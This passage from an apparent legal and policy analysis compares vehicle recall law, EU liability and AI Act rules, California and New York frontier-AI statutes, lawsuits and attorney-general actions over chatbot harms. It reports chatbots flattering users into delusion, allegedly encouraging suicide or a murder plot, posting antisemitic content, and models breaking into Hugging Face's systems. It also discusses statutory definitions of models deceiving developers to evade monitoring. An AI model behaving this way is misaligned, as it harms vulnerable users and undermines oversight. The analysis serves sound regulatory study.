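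The limit exists mostly because of cost. Recalling physical goods can be very expensive, and a jury that hears about one injury is poorly placed to decide whether a company should retrieve a million machines. Regulators can compare the risk with the cost across the whole market. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI, for example, replaced the GPT-4o update for all users in about a day.

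The rule may also discourage voluntary recalls, because a company that starts one takes on a duty to do it properly. If a court treated OpenAI's rollback as a recall, a user harmed by the restored version could argue that OpenAI should have tested that version for sycophancy first. OpenAI would probably answer that it was reasonable to return quickly to a model people had been using for weeks. It might well win, but it would not have faced this particular argument if it had done nothing.

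But doing nothing would also carry legal risk. A lawnmower maker supplies each machine once, while a chatbot developer arguably supplies its product again in every conversation. If the developer keeps serving a version it knows is dangerous, someone harmed the following week could bring an ordinary claim, without relying on section 11, that the product was defective or lacked a warning when they received it. Section 11 would matter a great deal for model weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer has permanently parted with those copies.

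### How vehicle law recalls software

Cars are different because Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the power to order recalls. NHTSA (2016) explained in a non-binding bulletin how it applies that power to automated driving. It considers software, including updates that owners install later, to be vehicle equipment.

A recall requires both a defect and an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can find a defect from failures alone, without knowing their cause. There must be more than a trivial number of failures, but they need not affect a large share of vehicles, and the agency considers how severe the harm would be. If engineers know the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if no failure has yet occurred on the road. NHTSA judges the risk by the harm it expects if the defect remains. If the fault is dangerous enough, a very small number of future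 injuries can make the risk unreasonable.

By that standard, a chatbot developer could not delay a recall just because its engineers were still looking for the cause. If Grok's answers praising Hitler had posed a comparable risk of injury, xAI also could not have avoided a recall by pointing out that they were only a small share of Grok's answers.

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days after the manufacturer or the agency determines that it is related to safety. The report must describe the defect, the number of vehicles, the proposed remedy and the events that led to the determination, including complaints and field reports and the dates they arrived. The manufacturer has 60 days from filing the report to notify owners, under the notification rules that NHTSA (2022) enforces. If the repair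 isn't ready, the manufacturer must still send that notice, then send another when the repair is available. The notice may not suggest that the vehicle has no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety.

Carmakers send these notices by first-class mail. Congress told NHTSA in 2015 to require electronic notices as well, and in January 2025 the agency was still proposing how to do it. In *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025), NHTSA favored messages addressed to individual owners, with broader electronic announcements for owners the manufacturer can't reach directly. According to 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), the head of the agency said in November 2026 that NHTSA regulates recalls by remote update like any other recall. Remote repairs usually reach a high share of vehicles. About 40% of owners give inconvenience as a main reason for not completing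 a recall repair.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behavior to the interaction of an existing feature with a software release dated August 20. The feature was meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

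| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | A Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on too early: the first known case |
| October 17 | NHTSA opened an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall |
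| December 8 | NHTSA received the recall report |
| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA announced a review of whether the fix had worked |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to its vehicles driving around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that media reports, not a report from the company, prompted the agency's first investigation.

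The recall report arrived on time. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025) gives December 8 as the date of receipt, four working days after Waymo concluded that it had a safety defect. Waymo reached that conclusion 71 days after the first known case and more than a month after deciding to fix the software. As with the FAA's reporting rule, the deadline started only once the company had reached it. Waymo could fairly say that it repaired the cars first and did the paperwork later, which is the better order, but an earlier report would have let the regulator check the repair sooner.

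Waymo's software repair needed checking. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had written on November 5 to reassure it about the software. Waymo was still installing the update until November 17, so some of those five violations may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. But a year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Its new review covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

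At least one later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this incident.

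Vehicle law also allows a recall to begin with a restriction on use. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, while still developing the final repair, it decided to recall 3,791 systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

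Waymo did not have to notify any owners in either recall because it owned every vehicle. That makes sense if notices are meant to get cars repaired, but passengers, parents and school bus drivers also had an interest in knowing. A chatbot developer is in a similar position because it runs the software itself and can replace every copy without asking anyone. If lawmakers copied the vehicle rules without changing who receives the notice, the developer could complete a recall without telling any users.

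A chatbot recall could borrow the public reporting requirement from these cases. NHTSA could revisit Waymo's repair because the company had to state what was wrong, what it had changed and when it had finished. Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI chose for themselves how much to publish about their fixes.

### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It covers compensation, while other EU laws cover reporting and recalls. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

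The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and software used over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business. The preamble also excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. Developers may therefore argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, and injured users will reply that the software that generated it was defective.

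A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability to learn after release, and any recall or other safety measure by a company or regulator. A recall can therefore serve as evidence against the company that carried it out. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the older one defective.

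The largest change for chatbot developers is that they can be liable for defects that arise after release. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defense if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has that ability for as long as the service lasts, so it can be liable if a later update makes the model dangerous, even if the first version was safe.

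The directive also lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test depends on what was discoverable, even if the company didn't know it, and covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer might have this defense when it releases a model and lose it months later, once researchers publish a method that would find the fault. EU countries may exclude this defense under certain conditions.

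The law also makes it easier for injured users to prove their claims. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In a case like GPT-4o's, a claimant could ask for the pre-launch test results and testers' comments, which OpenAI disclosed only in outline.

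The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and some loss of data. Someone who developed a diagnosed illness because of a flattering chatbot might have a claim, but someone who lost only money by following its advice to quit a good job would not.

Each EU country has until December 9 to write these rules into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a company directly under the directive, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software. However, under the directive's preamble, a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Developers and claimants are likely to dispute which updates are substantial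 enough to make a model a new product.

### Is a chatbot a product in American courts?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It extends the term to things such as electricity when their distribution and use are similar, but it excludes services. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court ruled that the book's content was not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product.

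A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. The company argued that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was not a product.

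In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed, including the failure-to-warn claims. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The distinction between defects and expression works well for missing age checks, but it is much harder to apply to sycophancy, where the alleged defect is a tendency to produce certain kinds of words.

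The ruling only let the case continue, and it doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o for months. They claimed that GPT-4o's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers. Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed in California that November.

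OpenAI replied to the Raines that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If true, these claims bear on what caused his death, but terms of use are not a warning that a model may worsen a crisis. The case also cannot depend on the update OpenAI withdrew, because Adam died on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before its release. The emails that Altman and other leaders received that March may matter more to a claim about post-sale warnings, since a court could ask what OpenAI should have learned from them and how soon.

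The number of suits is still growing. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in San Francisco on October 16, 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another suit, which Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported in November, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him. No jury appears to have decided any of the GPT-4o cases yet.

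According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

That defense is much stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have predicted one man's crime than against a claim under section 10. Section 10 requires knowledge that the product poses a substantial risk, but not knowledge of who will be hurt. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake can warn all its drivers without knowing which one will crash. The plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of a pattern of similar conversations. The plaintiff would also have to show that a warning to users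 would have made a difference, and it probably would not have to a man already planning a shooting.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against almost any kind of unfair or deceptive business practice, so it doesn't need to settle whether a chatbot is a product. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children.

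The FTC's 2026 inquiries go further. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

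A practice is unfair under the FTC's statute if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Silence about a known hazard could be unfair because users can't avoid a danger they can't know about. The FTC would have to prove substantial injury, which is difficult when the harm is a bad decision or a worsening delusion. A company could also deceive customers by advertising a model as safe after its own staff had found otherwise. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

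## Which AI behaviors must be reported, and who can order a model withdrawn?

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York would not clearly require developers to report Sydney, the flattering GPT-4o update or Grok's antisemitic posts if they happened today. The EU comes closest, because it requires developers of the most capable models to report serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission can also have a model taken off the EU market, a power that California and New York have not given their AI regulators.

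These laws are very new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI. California's governor signed a reporting law that September, and New York's signed one in December.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

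- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The harm has to have happened. A system that nearly kills someone does not meet the definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "indirectly" broadly. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. Serious harm to health includes a hospital stay or a psychological illness that prevents ordinary daily activities. So a chatbot that reinforced a user's disabling delusion could have caused a serious incident.

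The Commission reads the part on fundamental rights much more narrowly. It would count only breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. Otherwise, it argues, authorities would receive many reports that require no action.

Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and the safety components of some regulated products. A general chatbot is not on the list, but it might still qualify as high-risk. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, developers should clearly exclude high-risk uses in all their documents. A ban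 in the terms of service won't be enough if the company's examples show customers how to screen job applicants.

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete. These thresholds for reporting are stricter than that of the FAA's 24-hour rule, which applies only once the manufacturer concludes that its product was at fault.

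The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft guidance gives software updates, configuration changes and edited logs as examples. The provider's lawyers might delay an urgent rollback because of this rule, but the provider can inform the authority with a single message and keep a copy of the faulty version.

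### Is Article 73 in effect?

On July 24, 2026, nine days before most of the AI Act was due to apply, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

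Article 73 was not postponed. It belongs to a chapter that has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until the new dates. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore tells companies that the reporting duty also starts on those dates, which is almost certainly how it will work in practice.

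Older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. For example, the high-risk rules will generally not cover a recruitment tool released before December 2, 2027, until the company significantly changes the tool's design. A developer might put off improvements to avoid the rules.

The Commission's guidance also appears to be unfinished. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025 for the guidance. The Commission released a draft the following month and took comments until November 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

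### What developers of general-purpose models must report

A separate duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track and document serious incidents, and to report these and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission.

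The Act doesn't specify how many days that allows. The deadlines are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines.

| What the incident led to | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: general-purpose models |
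|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread across EU countries | 15 days |

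Under the Code, the developer must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then OpenAI had told the Office about the July attack, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but might not require one in future cases.

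*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Apparently the companies had not already told the Commission all of this.

Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. All the models in the three chatbot episodes are that old.

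### Who can order a withdrawal in the EU?

The first duty falls on the provider. Under Article 20, one of the postponed rules, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its distributors and deployers. If a bank's credit-scoring system appeared to break the Act, the system's provider would have to tell the bank, but Article 20 would not require it to tell the bank's customers.

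A national authority can act if the provider doesn't. When it thinks a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider fails to do so, the authority can itself remove the system from the national market. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

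The Omnibus moved much of this work to the AI Office. The Office now supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It would therefore handle ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and Grok on X. The national authority would usually still supervise a pharmacy chain's chatbot that runs on another company's model. A company that ignores an order from the Office to correct a system can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

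These powers are poorly suited to a chatbot that is dangerous but not classed as high-risk. An authority can order a withdrawal when a system breaks the Act, but the Act has few rules for such a chatbot. It must tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the Act doesn't forbid it to flatter them. Authorities can also act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if it is high-risk. The EU's general product-safety rules, which the Act extends to AI systems, might fill the gap if the risk is serious enough, but nobody seems to have tested this on a chatbot.

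Grok's image tool is an easier case. The ban on AI tools for fake nude images, which took effect on December 2, also covers child sexual abuse material. It applies to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The AI Office can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks this ban, without waiting for the high-risk rules to apply.

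Under a separate power over general-purpose models, the Commission can ask a developer for information, test the model, and then request that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to follow up the current information requests with all the other steps if necessary. The Commission has not publicly ordered any model off the market.

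### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
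2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

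The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can occur without harm. It resembles the aviation rule requiring manufacturers to report a defect that could cause an accident.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

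The public will see very little of these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary with anonymized totals, but the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A reader might learn that California received two reports in a year, but not which companies sent them or whether they involved a model she uses.

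SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The law relies on transparency, and the Office of Emergency Services can't order a developer to stop offering a model.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final amendments, which the governor signed in March 2026, brought most of its definitions into line with California's. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the reporting deadline a major difference from California's law. Developers must report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also tell the police or a public safety agency within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical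 injury.

New York also defines more carefully when the deadline starts to run. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion, as Waymo could under the vehicle rules. Lawyers will still dispute which facts were enough and when the developer learned them.

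The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the new office must produce anonymized annual summaries, starting in January 2028, and has no power to order a model withdrawn.

### Federal law and the White House Accord

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents. The Trump administration wants one federal law to replace the differing state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden the California or New York law. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules, both states can let developers comply with state law by following the federal rules.

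The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, from November, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

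None of these deadlines concerns reporting an incident or withdrawing a model. An outside auditor might find a fault that the company had ignored, but only if the auditor sees user complaints as well as test results. Microsoft, which ran Sydney, is not among the six companies. The commitments to the president are voluntary, so a company that misses a date does not break the law, although the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps act if the company had misled its customers about it.

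### Would the three episodes be reportable now?

For this comparison, suppose each episode happens again in 2027, after New York's law has taken effect, with a new model large enough that every law covers it.

| Episode | Reportable in the EU? | To whom, and how soon? | Reportable in California or New York? | Must the company tell users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's hostile messages | Probably not | Nobody | No | No |
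| GPT-4o's flattery | Doubtful: only if it probably contributed to a death or serious illness | AI Office, within 10 days for a death or 15 for an illness | Almost certainly not | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Doubtful: only if they count as a large-scale breach of fundamental-rights law | AI Office, within 15 days | No | No |

Article 73 doesn't apply in any of these cases, because none of the three chatbots was designed or marketed for a high-risk use. The answers under EU law therefore depend on the duty for general-purpose models.

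Sydney frightened and insulted people, but it is not known to have seriously harmed anyone's health. If a user had needed hospital treatment after a conversation with it, Microsoft might have had to report the incident.

When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, it had not publicly linked that version to any injury and was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It might have learned of a serious case only when a family wrote to it or sued, perhaps months later. The 10 or 15 days would start then, too late for a warning to help other users of the update.

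California's SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report on the GPT-4o update. The law doesn't define loss of control, so someone could argue that a model has escaped its developer's control if it ignores its instructions and encourages a suicide. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that its developer can't stop or correct, and OpenAI replaced the update in about a day.

It is unclear whether Grok's posts count as a reportable breach of rights. They praised Hitler and attacked people for having Jewish surnames, which plainly threatens the dignity of a group, and they appeared on a platform with a vast audience. But the Commission's examples of reportable breaches mostly involve systems that make decisions about people, such as refusing them a loan, and a chatbot's posts are not much like these. The guidance is also only a draft, written for high-risk systems.

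xAI could also argue that its model was not at fault, since it blamed instructions that a code update had added. That would probably fail, because the Code of Practice covers incidents in which a model was only indirectly involved. Separately, the Commission can use the Digital Services Act to examine how X handled the risk of illegal posts, as it is doing with Grok's images.

The last column is the same for every episode because these laws require reports to be sent to officials. Officials may warn the public, and the AI Office must publish any formal decision that a company has broken the rules. But a formal decision can take months, and affected users would learn of it only if they came across it.

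### Are the triggers too narrow?

Regulators have good reasons to want few reports. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that roughly 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it had to report each of them and an official spent 15 minutes on each report, reading them all would take about 140,000 hours, or a year's work for 70 people. Most reports would describe people the chatbot had not harmed, and an urgent report about a cyberattack could sit unread among them.

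Narrow triggers are also easier to follow. A company can usually tell whether someone has died or its weights have been stolen, but "excessive flattery" has no agreed threshold. If missing a report carries a $1 million penalty, a threshold that vague will lead cautious companies to report every odd conversation and less cautious ones to argue that nothing qualified. SB 53's narrow scope also spares smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

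But narrow triggers can miss a lot of harm when it is spread across many separate incidents. Suppose a fault leads one person to a fatal decision in every 100 million conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, it would kill one person every ten days, or about 36 a year. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, so the fault would never reach it. Under the FAA's ceiling of three expected deaths, the fault could go uncorrected for only about a month.

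In the EU each of those deaths might be reportable, but the developer would have to know about it. The developer has the conversation but may not know that the user died, and the family may never have seen the conversation. Even if they share what they know, the user may already have been ill, so nobody can say with confidence that the chatbot contributed. The pattern might be clear only across thousands of conversations, which usually only the developer can examine.

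The objection about volume applies only to individual reports. A developer could instead send a regulator a one-page monthly estimate of the share of its conversations that show signs of crisis, and an official could see at once if that share had doubled after an update. OpenAI voluntarily published such an estimate in October 2025. The figures would be rough, and companies would measure them differently, but a sudden change in one company's figures would still be informative.

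The planned annual summaries in California and New York won't include such changes, because they cover only critical safety incidents. New York could add such reporting without new legislation, since the RAISE Act lets the new office add reporting requirements by regulation.

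## What should users be told, and when should a recall be compulsory?

On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories asked 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, to notify people directly if a chatbot had exposed them to potentially harmful flattery or delusion. They also asked the companies to publish how fast they would respond to such outputs, and to recall any product whose dangerous outputs they couldn't stop. Existing law did not clearly require companies to take any of these steps after the Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok episodes.

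### What the attorneys general asked for

The letter's 16 requests included a public timeline for responding to incidents, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Others were for the companies to log incidents and fixes publicly, publish complaint statistics, and permanently display a warning on the screen where people type.

Much of the attorneys general's wording closely follows a list that Georgetown Law (2025) had published five weeks earlier. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, who wrote the list, had all held senior posts at federal consumer protection agencies. They wanted a "Flo notice" with specific examples of the harmful outputs. Flo is a period-tracking app whose maker agreed, in a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, to tell users that it had shared their health data. The attorneys general kept the direct notice but unfortunately left out the examples, without which people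 may not recognize that they have been flattered.

On recalls, the attorneys general pointed to a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees recalls of household goods. They didn't say how many dangerous outputs should lead to a recall, how severe the outputs had to be, or how long a company could try to fix the product first. Nguyen and colleagues had also left the threshold open, listing it among the questions officials should ask companies.

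The letter's definition of "delusional output" is far too broad for a notice duty. It covers anything false or likely to mislead, as well as outputs that make the chatbot seem human. If 2% of 10 million daily conversations contained a factual mistake, a company would have to send 200,000 notices a day, many of them about minor errors such as a wrong football score.

Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and shared its concerns, and that Microsoft declined to comment. The attorneys general gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to the changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). No company appears to have published a reply. Six weeks after the deadline, OpenAI's *An update on our mental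 health-related work* (2026) described parental controls and a planned feature for naming a trusted contact. These measures may protect people in future, but they don't tell users about faults that have already affected them.

Kentucky then sued Character Technologies, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, asking about sycophancy among other subjects, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported.

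By mid-October at least eight more states, including five that had signed the December letter, had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported their claims that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled people about its safety testing. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. A settlement might eventually create a duty to notify users. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state.

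### How an outsider reports a flaw

The person who first notices a fault often works outside the company. Computer-security researchers, who have about 30 years' experience with this, report a weakness privately to the maker, give it time to prepare a fix, and only then publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a similar process for AI flaws, which it defines as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated purpose and limits.

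*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw more widely, as anything that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition builds partly on a 2025 paper that Longpre led. The difference matters for hidden features, because a pilot who found MCAS working exactly as Boeing intended might have had nothing to report under the narrower definition.

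Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted flaw reports. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although engineers also need to know the version and how the person accessed the model. Since even experts struggle to report flaws, it is unsurprising that a user in India complained about Sydney on a general support forum.

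The researchers built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, which works as follows:

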